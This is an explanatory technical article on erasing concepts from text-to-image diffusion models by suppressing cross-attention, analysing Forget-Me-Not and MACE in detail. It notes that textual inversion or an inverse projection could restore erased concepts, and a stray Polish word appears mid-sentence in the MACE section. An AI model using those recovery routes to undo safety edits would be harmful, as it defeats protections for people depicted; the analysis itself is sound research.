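# Erasing concepts from image generators by suppressing their cross-attention maps

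## How the words of a prompt reach the image

Concept erasure means changing a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing a target concept but still produces everything else. The target may be a person, an object, an artist's style or a category such as nudity. Models like Stable Diffusion can produce these because they were trained on billions of captioned pictures from the web that include them. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe erasure as a proactive alternative to external filters.

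One family of methods works on cross-attention, the layers through which the words of a prompt affect the image. *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion so that the concept tokens, the pieces of the prompt that name the target concept, receive almost no attention. It does this with an attention suppression loss, a training objective that lowers the attention on those tokens. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses an attention suppression loss and combines it with other edits. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) groups the two as attention-based methods, separate from those that steer the model's noise predictions and those that solve for new weights in one algebraic step.

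### Removing noise step by step

A diffusion model is a neural network that predicts the noise in a picture. To train one, developers take an image $x_0$, draw random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and mix the two in a proportion that depends on the timestep $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 at $t=0$ to about 0 at the last timestep, $T$, so the picture is nearly clean at low $t$ and nearly pure noise at high $t$. The network receives the mixture, the timestep and the caption. Training minimises the squared difference between the noise the network predicts and the noise that was added.

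Generation starts from pure noise at $T$. At each step, the sampler subtracts part of the noise the network predicts, then repeats with the slightly cleaner result until $t$ reaches zero. The sampler can skip noise levels. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) used 50 steps, each spanning 20 of the 1,000 training levels. They found that the overall shape of the picture emerges in the first steps and the texture in later ones.

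In the setup that they describe, the sampler uses two predictions at each step, one with the prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and scales the difference between them by a factor $w$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

The same weights produce the empty-prompt prediction, which can generate pictures by itself. So the network can use at least some of what it has learned about how things look without being given any words.

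Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. A separate network, the autoencoder, first learns to compress pictures into a much smaller grid of numbers and to expand them again. The diffusion model then removes noise from the small grid, and the autoencoder turns the finished grid into a picture in a single pass. An "image position" below means one cell of this grid, which corresponds to a patch of the final picture.

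### From prompt to embeddings

A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors called embeddings, one for each token (a word or part of a word). It splits the text into tokens, looks up an initial vector for each in a table, and passes these vectors through layers that mix information between them. Stable Diffusion uses the pretrained text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The encoder has about 123 million parameters and the denoiser about 860 million, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

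CLIP's encoder always handles 77 tokens. For the prompt "a photo of a puppy", with one token per word, they are these:

| Position | Token | What its embedding can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start token | nothing but itself |
| 2–5 | "a", "photo", "of", "a" | the start token and the words so far |
| 6 | "puppy" | the whole phrase |
| 7 | end token | the whole prompt, which it summarises |
| 8–77 | padding tokens | the whole prompt and the padding before them |

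The right-hand column follows from two design choices in the text encoder that *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out. The encoder has a causal mask, so each token can draw information only from itself and the tokens before it. It also lacks the padding mask that other language models use to keep the padding at the end free of content. Image models don't mask the padding afterwards either, so the denoiser can use these tokens like any others, as *Padding Tone* (2025) describes.

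Tokens that do not name the target concept can therefore still contain traces of it, called residual information. How much of the concept these traces hold has to be measured by experiment. In CLIP, a token's embedding can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so Zhang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues are a little too broad in describing each token as sharing information with the entire prompt. For example, the embedding of "photo" can contain information about the puppy in "a puppy in a photo" but not in "a photo of a puppy".

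### Cross-attention

The denoiser of Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its grid of image features in stages and then enlarges it again. Yi and colleagues describe its basic block as three modules in sequence. The residual module consists of convolutions, which combine each position with its near neighbours. The self-attention module lets every image position draw on every other, and the cross-attention module lets every image position draw on the tokens of the prompt. The timestep enters through the residual modules and the prompt through cross-attention. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same division for Stable Diffusion 1. Zhang and colleagues count 16 cross-attention layers in all.

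Consider one such layer at one timestep. Learned weight matrices turn the feature at each image position into a query, and turn the embedding of each token into a key and a value. Stacked up, these vectors form the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The layer compares every query with every key by a dot product and divides by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. It then applies the softmax function to each row, which converts any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one:

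$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

$A$ has one row per image position and one column per token, so a 16 by 16 grid of positions gives 256 rows and 77 columns. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $j$'s value has at position $i$. Each row contains the weights of all the tokens at one position, and these sum to one. Each column contains one token's weights at all 256 positions. Arranged on the grid, these weights form the token's attention map, a grey picture of where the token has influence. A column can sum to almost anything, so a map can be dark nearly everywhere.

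A token's key determines how much attention the token gets, and its value determines what it contributes. The layer adds $AV$ to its input image features and passes on the sum.

Most of the attention in a typical row goes to the start token, although that token carries no information about the prompt. Yi and colleagues averaged the weights over a large set of prompts and found that the start token received more than 0.9 of the attention throughout. In a made-up example, a position on the puppy's ear might give 0.92 to the start token, 0.04 to "puppy" and 0.04 to everything else. An attention suppression loss acts on the weight for "puppy" at every position it covers. With 16 layers and 50 steps, a single picture has 800 attention maps for "puppy", before counting the several copies of this computation, called heads, that each layer runs in parallel.

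Cross-attention uses the text embeddings to update the image features at each layer, but the embeddings stay as the encoder produced them. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX instead use joint attention, in which text and image tokens attend to each other in the same layer and both change, as *Padding Tone* explains. Forget-Me-Not and MACE were built for the older models that use cross-attention.

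### What erasure asks for

Lu and colleagues set out three criteria for a good erasure. Efficacy means that prompts with the target phrase no longer produce the concept, though the picture should still look natural. Generality extends this to synonyms, so if the target is "puppy", "a photo of a pup" should not produce one either. Specificity means that unrelated concepts come out as before, so "a photo of a teapot" should be unaffected. Specificity is harder to achieve for concepts close to the target. Zhang and colleagues want a model that has lost "corgi" to draw some other dog, and Lu and colleagues tested whether Bill Murray survives the erasure of Bill Clinton, whose name shares a token with his.

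Li and colleagues add persistence as a criterion. People who download an open model often fine-tune it, and that training may weaken or even reverse an erasure that met the other criteria when the model was released.

Downloads are also the main reason for editing weights. A company that keeps its model behind an interface can filter the output or steer the sampler away from certain content. Once people have the code, they can delete the filter, as Lu and colleagues point out. The other obvious remedy, cleaning the data and training again, takes more than 150,000 GPU hours for Stable Diffusion, and the limited evidence on how well it works is discouraging. On 4,703 prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate images, a nudity detector found 743 exposed body parts in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 586 in that of version 2.1, whose developers had curated the training data. (The count includes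 feet and armpits, so it is a rough measure.) Fine-tuning takes far less computation. Zhang and colleagues report erasures in as little as 30 seconds, and the change is in the weights that people download.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, recurs in this work. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method for language models, where it cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. MACE trains one such addition for each target concept.

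Textual inversion freezes the whole model and optimises one new token embedding until prompts containing it reproduce a few given images. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to personalise models from three to five pictures, but it can also be used to search for an input that brings back an erased concept.

### Why attention looked like the place to intervene

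The idea came from image editing. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted the attention maps of Google's Imagen model and saw that the pixels of a bear respond most to the word "bear". They then showed that changing the maps changes the picture. When they generated a lemon cake and reused its maps for a prompt that named another kind of cake, the new cake kept the shape of the old one. When they scaled the map of "fluffy" in "a fluffy red ball" up or down, the ball became more or less fluffy. Erasing a concept with an attention suppression loss is in effect an attempt to scale its map down permanently.

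In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how well the maps match objects in Stable Diffusion 2 images. They summed each noun's maps over all layers, heads and steps, kept the bright part, and compared it with outlines of the object that they had drawn by hand. They scored the match by intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. With the best brightness cut-off, the score was between 58 and 65 per cent, depending on the set of prompts and nouns, compared with about 20 per cent for marking the whole picture as the object. This is a strong result for a model that was not trained to outline objects.

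Cross-attention maps give only imperfect control over individual words. Tang and colleagues found that an adjective's map extends far beyond the object it describes, and that changing only the adjective alters the whole scene. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (2024), a classifier given only a word's attention map could identify with high accuracy which animal or colour the word named, so the maps encode more than location. Suppressing a map may therefore disturb more than the placement of one object.

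There is also a gap in the logic. Lu and colleagues reason that a concept that appears in a picture should strongly influence some patches, so its tokens' maps should be bright there. They infer that if the maps are darkened, the concept should not appear. This inference is valid if the premise holds for every way a concept can get into a picture, but the evidence for the premise comes from intact models and prompts that name the object. That evidence gives little support for the premise when a model has been trained to keep those maps dark, or when the concept enters through a synonym, an optimised embedding or a half-finished image.

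The two founding papers also differ in their goals. Zhang and colleagues define forgetting as "attenuating the strong correlation between a target concept and its expected visual representation". This definition concerns prompt grounding, the link from a word in the prompt to the part of the image that shows it. Lu and colleagues want a model that is "incapable of generating images" of the concept. This is much closer to removal, where the model can no longer produce the concept by any means.

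The output for an erased prompt doesn't show whether the model has lost the concept or only stopped connecting the word to it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind MACE, observe in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model also draws something coherent when the prompt is a random string of letters. A coherent picture without a puppy could therefore come from a model that can no longer draw puppies or from one that treats the word "puppy" as noise. They call the first kind of erasure destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance, and they expect the second to fail once someone finds another input that leads to the concept. Does attention suppression remove the target concept, or does it only weaken prompt grounding and leave the model able to draw the concept from other inputs?

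## Forget-Me-Not: fine-tuning on attention scores alone

The case for Forget-Me-Not is based on an experiment with an unmodified model. In the 2024 workshop version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photo of Elon Musk" and set the attention scores of "Elon Musk" to zero during generation. The resulting image showed a different middle-aged man.

Setting the columns for "Elon" and "Musk" in the attention matrix $A$ to zero removes both tokens' values from the sum $AV$ at every image position and leaves the other tokens' weights unchanged. The model still drew a man of roughly Musk's age. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to residual information that the text encoder had already passed from the name to other tokens.

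This is plausible, and CLIP's causal mask narrows down where the information can be. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) plotted the encoder's attention in *Uni-AdaVD* and saw the mask's effect. The name comes last in "a photo of Elon Musk", so the embeddings of the words before it can't contain anything about Musk. If the explanation is right, the information that produced the middle-aged man came from the end token and the roughly 70 padding tokens after it. Zeroing those columns too would have been a good check, but Zhang and colleagues don't report trying it, and they illustrate the effect with a single example.

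Zhang and colleagues call the anonymous man the model's "natural fallback" and argue that an erasure should produce something like him. Other methods specify in advance what the model should do instead. One, which they call ACTD, trains the model to treat the target concept as a replacement chosen by the user, so that "a grumpy cat" gives an ordinary cat. Another, ESD, trains the model's predictions to point away from the concept. They compared both with Forget-Me-Not on "french horn". ACTD used "instrument" as the replacement, which Stable Diffusion mostly draws as a violin, so the horns turned into violins. ESD spoiled the model's violins as well as its horns. Forget-Me-Not removed the horn and kept the violin recognisable, at least in the pictures they show.

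The fallback is attractive for someone who wants a usable picture, but less encouraging as evidence that the concept was removed. Forget-Me-Not attributes the man's sex and age to the words "Elon Musk". Part of the concept therefore reached the image even though the attention on its name was exactly zero, the lowest that training could push it.

### The training loop

Users who download a model can delete the code that zeroes the scores, so Forget-Me-Not trains the U-Net to produce low scores without that code. In an early project report from March 2023, Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained to lower these scores will become less sensitive to the concept and ultimately forget it.

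The training needs a few reference images of the target concept, real or generated, and a prompt that names it. One pass of the loop goes like this:

1. Pick a reference image $x_0$, a prompt such as "a photo of Elon Musk", and the list $I$ of the positions that the concept tokens have in that prompt.
2. Pick a timestep $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, and draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$.
3. Mix the two into a noisy image $x_t$, as in ordinary diffusion training.
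4. Run the U-Net once on $x_t$, $t$ and the embedded prompt. Keep the attention matrices of all 16 cross-attention layers and ignore the noise prediction.
5. Square every score in the columns of the concept tokens and add up the squares.
6. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this sum, then start again.

Written out, with $\ell$ for the layer, $i$ for the image position and $j$ for the token, the loss is

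$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{16}\;\sum_{j\in I}\;\sum_{i}\big(A^{(\ell)}_{ij}\big)^2$$

Zhang and colleagues call Forget-Me-Not's loss the attention re-steering loss. The project report illustrates it with a toy layer that has nine image positions and eight tokens, and three of the tokens stand for the concept. The attention matrix has 72 entries, and the loss uses the 27 in the concept columns.

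Squaring makes positions with high attention scores dominate the loss. One position with a score of 0.4 adds as much as a hundred positions with scores of 0.04. The loss also sums the scores instead of averaging them, so a layer with a 32 by 32 grid contributes four times as many terms as one with a 16 by 16 grid.

Ordinary diffusion training would now compare the predicted noise with $\epsilon$. This loop uses $\epsilon$ only to make the noisy image, and no term of the loss depends on the predicted noise. Zhang and colleagues stress this in the project report and consider it a strength, because it shows that attention scores alone are enough to fine-tune a diffusion model. It also means they don't have to collect a clean dataset.

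Because the loss uses only attention scores, it contains no information about what a good picture looks like and no term that protects other concepts. A U-Net that gave all its attention to the start token, whatever the prompt, would have zero loss but ignore text altogether. The loss can't distinguish this model from one that has lost only Elon Musk. The main safeguard is to stop early. In the March 2023 preprint, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues runs "until Concept forgotten", and in the 2024 version it runs for a fixed number of steps. Either way, somebody has to choose the stopping point, and a bad choice leaves the concept visible or damages the rest of the model.

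The reference images matter more than the formula suggests, because they determine the queries and therefore which visual features the training makes less attentive to the word. In the project report, Zhang and colleagues used generated pictures of the fruit as references for "apple". Afterwards the prompt produced something like an orange in one picture and the computer company's logo in another. In the later versions they targeted the brand instead, and the prompt produced the fruit. The training probably lowers the scores that "apple" gets from fruit-like or logo-like features, depending on the references, and affects the other sense of the word less.

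### What counts as forgetting

Zhang and colleagues define forgetting differently in the project report, the preprint and the 2024 workshop version. In the project report, a model has forgotten a concept if the images it generates from a prompt no longer contain what the prompt used to evoke, while other concepts keep their quality. The preprint describes forgetting as "the disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents". The workshop version aims only to attenuate the correlation between the two, which is a weaker claim because disentanglement suggests a clean separation, whereas attenuation is a matter of degree. The claim in the abstract also weakened, from erasing concepts "without impairing" the generation of other content in the preprint to doing so "without significantly impairing" it in the workshop version.

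All three definitions concern prompt grounding, not removal. But the preprint also sets four goals for research on forgetting, and the first is to remove the target concept from the model as far as possible. A comparison table marks Forget-Me-Not as meeting this goal.

The preprint contains a good test for this stronger claim, which Zhang and colleagues apply to a rival method, token blacklisting, that deletes the embeddings of the concept's name. They object that textual inversion can recover the concept, so blacklisting "doesn't forget anything in actuality". The objection is fair, and it should apply equally to Forget-Me-Not. If an optimised embedding brings Musk back after the fine-tuning, the model has not forgotten him by their own standard.

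A second application shows even more clearly that the method works on the link between word and image. The prompt "a photo of mango" often gives pictures of dogs, because people name their dogs Mango and post photos of them. A negative prompt, which is text that the sampler steers away from, doesn't fix this. With "dog" as the negative prompt, the pictures show cats instead, since Mango is a popular name for them too, and Zhang and colleagues report that "animal" doesn't help either. After fine-tuning with Forget-Me-Not, the prompt gives the fruit. Similarly, the prompt "James Bond" gives other actors after training suppresses Daniel Craig.

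Forget-Me-Not calls this concept correction. Correcting "mango" is meant to weaken the word's link to dogs while leaving the model able to draw them. The training procedure is the same as for erasure, so erasure probably also changes a word's meaning rather than destroying visual knowledge. However, Forget-Me-Not doesn't report whether the corrected model still draws dogs as well as before.

### The visual denoising loss

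The 2024 version adds a second loss that does use the noise prediction. Zhang and colleagues first generate pairs of pictures. One picture, $x_0$, shows the target concept. The other, $\tilde x_0$, comes from the same model with the attention on the concept tokens set to zero, so it shows the natural fallback. They add noise to $x_0$ to get $x_t$, let the U-Net predict that noise, and work out from the prediction what the clean picture would be. The loss is the mean squared error between this estimate and the fallback picture:

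$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}} = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat x_0,\tilde x_0)$$

The formula leaves out the prompt, but presumably the U-Net receives the one that names the concept. Substituting the definition of $x_t$ gives the prediction for which the loss is zero:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t) = \epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;(x_0-\tilde x_0)$$

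Where the two pictures agree, the second term vanishes and the target is the noise, as in ordinary training. Where they differ, the target also includes the difference between Musk and the other man, as extra noise for the sampler to subtract. This fits the paper's remark that the loss concentrates training on the concept itself, because the paired pictures share much of their minor structure. The shared background now has an ordinary denoising target, which supplies part of what the basic loss lacks, but prompts about other things still have no protection.

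As a side effect of its formula, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}}$ weights errors at the noisiest timesteps far more heavily than the rest, which the paper doesn't discuss. The loss equals the squared error in the noise prediction multiplied by $(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$, which is 1 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5 and 99 when it is 0.01. Generation begins with the noisiest timesteps, and Yi and colleagues found that they determine the overall shape of the picture.

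With this loss, whatever the model falls back to drawing becomes a training target. This target is much like the replacements that Zhang and colleagues criticise in other methods, except that the model supplies it instead of a person. Any residual information that gets past the zeroed columns is already in $\tilde x_0$, so the training reinforces it.

It is unclear how much the new loss helps. Zhang and colleagues write that one can use the two losses separately or together, but neither of their ablations compares them. The 2024 version also reports Memorization Scores, their measure of how well a concept's name still matches its images, for seven concepts. All seven pairs of values are identical to the preprint's to the third decimal, so they presumably describe models trained before the visual denoising loss existed.

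### What the public code does

According to its public record, Zhang and colleagues' official repository dates from March 2023 and was last updated on 17 July 2023. Its instructions describe only the attention loss. Anyone who runs this code is therefore testing the preprint's method, even if they cite the 2024 version.

The code differs from the formula in one respect. As the excerpt from Zhang and colleagues shows, it collects the concept tokens' scores from every layer and head into one list and takes the norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The formula uses the sum of squares itself. Both have the same minimum, but the sum of squares flattens out near zero and the norm does not, so training with the norm keeps reducing the scores after they have become small.

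An optional setting adds the end token to the loss. Zhang and colleagues mention it in the repository's instructions without saying when to use it, and neither paper compares results with and without it. If the middle-aged man came through the end token, this setting should make him less prominent, though it would still leave the padding tokens out of the loss. It also carries a risk, because every prompt has an end token, and a U-Net trained to attend less to it for Musk may do the same for other prompts.

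The instructions also contain advice that appears in neither paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, when erasing a person, it could help to use only the attention scores for the pixels of the face instead of those for the whole image. A photo of Musk also contains a background and clothes, and there is little reason for the loss to train those regions to ignore his name. The code excerpt selects the right tokens but keeps every image position, so users have to add the restriction themselves. MACE later made such a restriction part of its method.

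### Which weights to train and which tokens to suppress

Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that change one component of a method to see what it contributes. The first compared training the entire U-Net with training only the cross-attention layers. Both worked in principle, but when the entire U-Net was trained, the model lost its ability to generate coherent pictures after fewer steps. With "broccoli" as the target, this happened before the forgetting was complete.

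The lack of a denoising term probably explains this. When the whole U-Net is trained, the optimiser can lower the attention scores by altering the convolutions and self-attention that generate the image, and the loss doesn't penalise the resulting damage. Training only the cross-attention layers leaves those other modules unchanged, but unrelated concepts may still be affected because every prompt passes through the same cross-attention weights.

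The second ablation varies the tokens whose attention is suppressed. Some targets are hard to put into words, such as a style the user knows only from a picture. For these, Zhang and colleagues first run textual inversion on the reference images, then suppress the attention on the resulting embeddings instead of on ordinary words. They call this step concept inversion and offer it as an option for any target. When the target was Musk, the edited model's pictures kept more of the original poses and details with concept inversion than with training on his plain name. This was also true of pictures of "a man", which wasn't the target. Their explanation is that a name has many associations, while an inverted embedding is more specific to the reference images.

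With "airplane" the result was reversed, as the plain word worked under the same settings and the inverted tokens failed. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues guess that minimising attention on these particular tokens quickly breaks the model's ability to generate pictures at all. The 2024 version reports the failure but omits the guess. According to the repository's instructions, the prompt templates, the starting words and the number of tokens all affect the inverted embeddings and hence the erasure, so the failure may be specific to one inversion.

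The evidence for both ablations is a few sample pictures per condition, with no counts. The broccoli collapse still shows that the attention loss can wreck a model before it erases the target. The airplane result is harder to interpret without repeated runs.

### Cost and limits

The 30-second erasures that Zhang and colleagues report take 35 optimisation steps. This is the best case, which they limit in a preprint caption to "certain concepts", such as Elon Musk. Their ablation images show training for up to 350 steps on broccoli and 550 on Van Gogh's style, even though they criticise other methods in the 2024 abstract for needing hundreds of steps.

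*UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark that compares nine erasure methods on styles and objects, reports a time of 350 seconds for Forget-Me-Not. That is more than ten times the advertised figure, though different hardware and settings may explain some of the gap. Forget-Me-Not was still the second fastest of the nine methods, whose times ranged from 95 seconds to more than eight hours. It used 17.9 GB of memory and 4.2 GB of storage, so at least in that set-up it was not the "lightweight patch" that *Forget-Me-Not* says the method can yield.

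Zhang and colleagues report that the method has trouble identifying and forgetting abstract concepts, and that successful forgetting may require manual tuning for each target. In the repository's instructions, they single out the number of training steps and the learning rate. Because the loss has no term for image quality or for other concepts, these two settings largely determine how much damage the erasure does. Tuning them for one celebrity is easy enough, but someone erasing a hundred would have to inspect the pictures for each one.

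## MACE: suppression inside a mask, combined with edits to other words

Lu and colleagues designed MACE, short for mass concept erasure, to erase up to a hundred targets. They argue that earlier fine-tuning methods fail at that scale because training on one target after another makes the model lose what it learned before, while training on all of them together makes the targets interfere with one another. They also object that most methods either don't account for information about the target that remains in the prompt's other words or train uniformly across timesteps.

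MACE has three stages. Closed-form cross-attention refinement first rewrites the keys and values of the words around the concept. LoRA training with an attention suppression loss then reduces attention to the concept tokens, using a separate LoRA module for each concept. Finally, a fusion step merges the modules into one set of weights.

The refinement solves a least-squares problem about text embeddings and uses no images. It doesn't measure or lower any attention map, although its name contains the word "attention" and it edits the cross-attention layers. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) lists MACE among closed-form editing methods and also calls it a hybrid. "Hybrid" is more accurate, because the suppression happens during gradient training, which comes between two algebraic steps.

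All three stages change only the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$, which turn text embeddings into keys and values. The text encoder, the query matrices, the self-attention layers and the convolutions keep their original weights, so anything they store about how an airplane looks remains.

### Rewriting the words around the concept

The refinement needs a replacement for the target, either its broader category or something generic. In the example that Lu and colleagues illustrate, the target is "airplane" and the replacement is "sky". They write the same prompt twice, as "photo of airplane" and "photo of sky", and run both through the text encoder. They then look for a new key matrix $W'_k$ that gives "photo" and "of" in the airplane prompt the keys that these words have in the sky prompt:

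$$\min_{W'_k}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|W'_k e_i^{f}-W_k e_i^{g}\big\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+m}\big\|W'_k e_i^{p}-W_k e_i^{p}\big\|^2$$

Here $e_i^f$ is the embedding of a surrounding word when the prompt contains the target, and $e_i^g$ is the embedding of the same word when the prompt contains the replacement instead. The embeddings $e_i^p$ come from text that the edit should not affect, and $\lambda_1$ sets how strongly the edit is penalized for affecting it. The same procedure gives a new value matrix.

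The problem is a linear regression, so it needs no training. Setting the derivative with respect to $W'_k$ to zero and collecting terms gives the solution directly:

$$W'_k=\Big(\sum_i W_k e_i^{g}(e_i^{f})^{\top}+\lambda_1\sum_i W_k e_i^{p}(e_i^{p})^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i e_i^{f}(e_i^{f})^{\top}+\lambda_1\sum_i e_i^{p}(e_i^{p})^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists as long as the embeddings span the whole embedding space, and the large number of protected ones makes this almost certain.

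The airplane example illustrates the formula but not the problem the formula is meant to solve. "Photo" and "of" come before the word that differs, so CLIP's causal mask gives them the same embeddings in both prompts. Their terms in the first sum therefore only penalize changes to their keys. The problem arises when words follow the target. Lu and colleagues also use templates such as "airplane in a photo", where the last three words can contain information about the airplane, and theyużywają the prompt "puppy on the grass" to show that residual information can produce a puppy. The end token and the padding also always follow the target, but Lu and colleagues mention only words when they describe the refinement.

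Lu and colleagues leave the concept tokens' keys out of the first sum to avoid harming other concepts that share the phrase. The concept's keys can still shift a little, because one matrix projects every token. MACE's algebra builds on *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), which solves nearly the same equation but applies it to the concept itself. For example, it gives an artist's name the keys and values of "art", or "nudity" those of an empty prompt. The main difference is that MACE applies the equation to the surrounding words and leaves the concept tokens for the suppression stage.

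The solution also has a property that matters for the question of removal. The old matrix $W_k$ stands at the left of both sums in the first bracket, so it factors out:

$$W'_k = W_k P,\qquad P=\Big(\sum_i e_i^{g}(e_i^{f})^{\top}+\lambda_1\sum_i e_i^{p}(e_i^{p})^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i e_i^{f}(e_i^{f})^{\top}+\lambda_1\sum_i e_i^{p}(e_i^{p})^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

$P$ depends only on text embeddings, so if the edit uses the same prompts and the same $\lambda_1$ everywhere, $P$ is the same for the keys and values in all 16 layers. The refined model then behaves exactly like the original model with every prompt embedding $e$ replaced by $Pe$. If $P$ is invertible, supplying $P^{-1}e$ instead of $e$ restores the original keys and values. The refinement alone is therefore a filter on the prompt and removes nothing from the image side of the model.

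The protected text comes by default from MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs. Users can add specific names to protect, with a separate weight $\lambda_3$. In the celebrity experiments, the replacement is "a person" (or "a woman" for Melania Trump alone), and the protected names are those of the 100 celebrities the model should still be able to generate. The default doesn't work for objects, because MS-COCO captions mention cats, dogs and airplanes, and protecting them would protect the targets. For objects, MACE therefore replaces the second sum with a general penalty on changing the matrix, $\|W'_k-W_k\|^2$.

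MACE still requires manual choices. For the ten object classes, $\lambda_1$ ranges from 0.1 for "truck" to 1,000 for "airplane", "cat" and "ship". The replacements for these classes were drawn at random, such as "ground" for "airplane" and "street" for "bird". A list of a hundred celebrities needs only one setting.

### The suppression loss inside the mask

For each target, Lu and colleagues generate eight pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They outline the target in each picture using Grounded-SAM, which combines a network that finds objects from a text description with one that traces their edges. This gives each picture a mask $M$, equal to 1 where the target appears and 0 elsewhere.

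Training then follows Forget-Me-Not's loop, with the refined U-Net and a prompt such as "photo of airplane". The difference is that the loss multiplies each concept token's attention map by the mask, position by position, before adding up the squares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=\sum_{j\in S}\sum_{\ell}\big\|A^{\,j}_{t,\ell}\odot M\big\|_F^2$$

$S$ is the set of concept tokens, $t$ is the timestep, $\ell$ is the layer, and $\odot$ is the elementwise product. The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. If the mask covered the whole image, this loss would be the same as Forget-Me-Not's.

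Suppose the airplane takes up 40 of the 256 positions in a 16 by 16 layer. The loss counts the attention on "airplane" at those 40 positions and ignores it at the other 216, which show sky. This follows Forget-Me-Not's advice to train on the face alone when erasing a person. The drawback is that the token can keep its attention in the background even when the loss is zero, and a position that is background in the eight training pictures may belong to the object in a new one.

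The quality of the masks seems to matter. Lu and colleagues warn in the instructions for their code that results may suffer if the masks are imprecise or missing. They don't say by how much, and neither of their ablation tables has a row without masks.

Like Forget-Me-Not's attention loss, the masked loss has no term for image quality. MACE limits the damage in other ways. Training lasts only 50 update steps per target, or 120 for explicit content, and it changes only a LoRA addition to each key and value matrix:

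$$\widehat W_k = W'_k+\Delta W_k,\qquad \Delta W_k = BD$$

The thin matrices $B$ and $D$ have inner dimension (rank) $r$, which is 1 in all the reported experiments. The largest key matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4 are 768 by 1,280, with nearly a million entries, while a rank-1 addition to one of them has only 2,048 trainable numbers. The addition can shift a token's key in only one direction, by an amount that depends on how well the token's embedding lines up with one learned vector. It also shifts the key of any other token whose embedding lines up with that vector. This is a problem when a target shares part of their name with someone the model should still be able to generate.

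### Which timesteps to train on

Forget-Me-Not draws the timestep uniformly. Lu and colleagues draw it from a density that favours fairly low noise:

$$\xi(t)=\frac{1}{Z}\Big(\sigma\big(\gamma(t-t_1)\big)-\sigma\big(\gamma(t-t_2)\big)\Big),\qquad t_1=200,\;\; t_2=400,\;\; \gamma=0.05$$

Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $Z$ makes the total probability 1. Subtracting one sigmoid from the other leaves a plateau between $t_1$ and $t_2$, and $\gamma$ sets how steep its edges are. With these values, about 86 per cent of draws fall between 200 and 400, compared with 20 per cent under uniform sampling. Fewer than one draw in a thousand is above 500, so a typical run of 50 steps never trains on the noisier half of the schedule. They call this concept-focal importance sampling.

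The purpose is to preserve the model's ability to generate other people who share a name with the target. Early in sampling, when the noise is high, a portrait is only a vague outline that could become anyone, and the identity settles later. Training that changed the model's behaviour at that early stage would affect everyone called Bill or Clinton, when it should affect only Bill Clinton.

The protection is indirect because the edited matrices don't depend on the timestep. A key that changes at $t=300$ changes equally at $t=900$, and only the query, which comes from the image features, differs. The early steps are therefore protected only to the extent that queries from very noisy images interact differently with the changed key. Lu and colleagues chose the three constants by trial and report that the gain is small when there are few targets or when the names don't overlap.

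### Fusing a hundred modules

After training, each target has its own $\Delta W_{k,i}$. An obvious way to combine them is a weighted sum in which the weights $\omega_i$ add up to 1:

$$\widehat W_k=W'_k+\sum_{i=1}^{q}\omega_i\,\Delta W_{k,i}$$

With a hundred equal weights, each module contributes a hundredth of its trained strength to every prompt, including prompts about other people.

MACE instead looks for a single matrix $W^*_k$ that imitates each module on that module's own prompts. For the prompts that name Bill Clinton, $W^*_k$ should give the keys that the Clinton module gives. For the protected text, it should give the keys of the original model:

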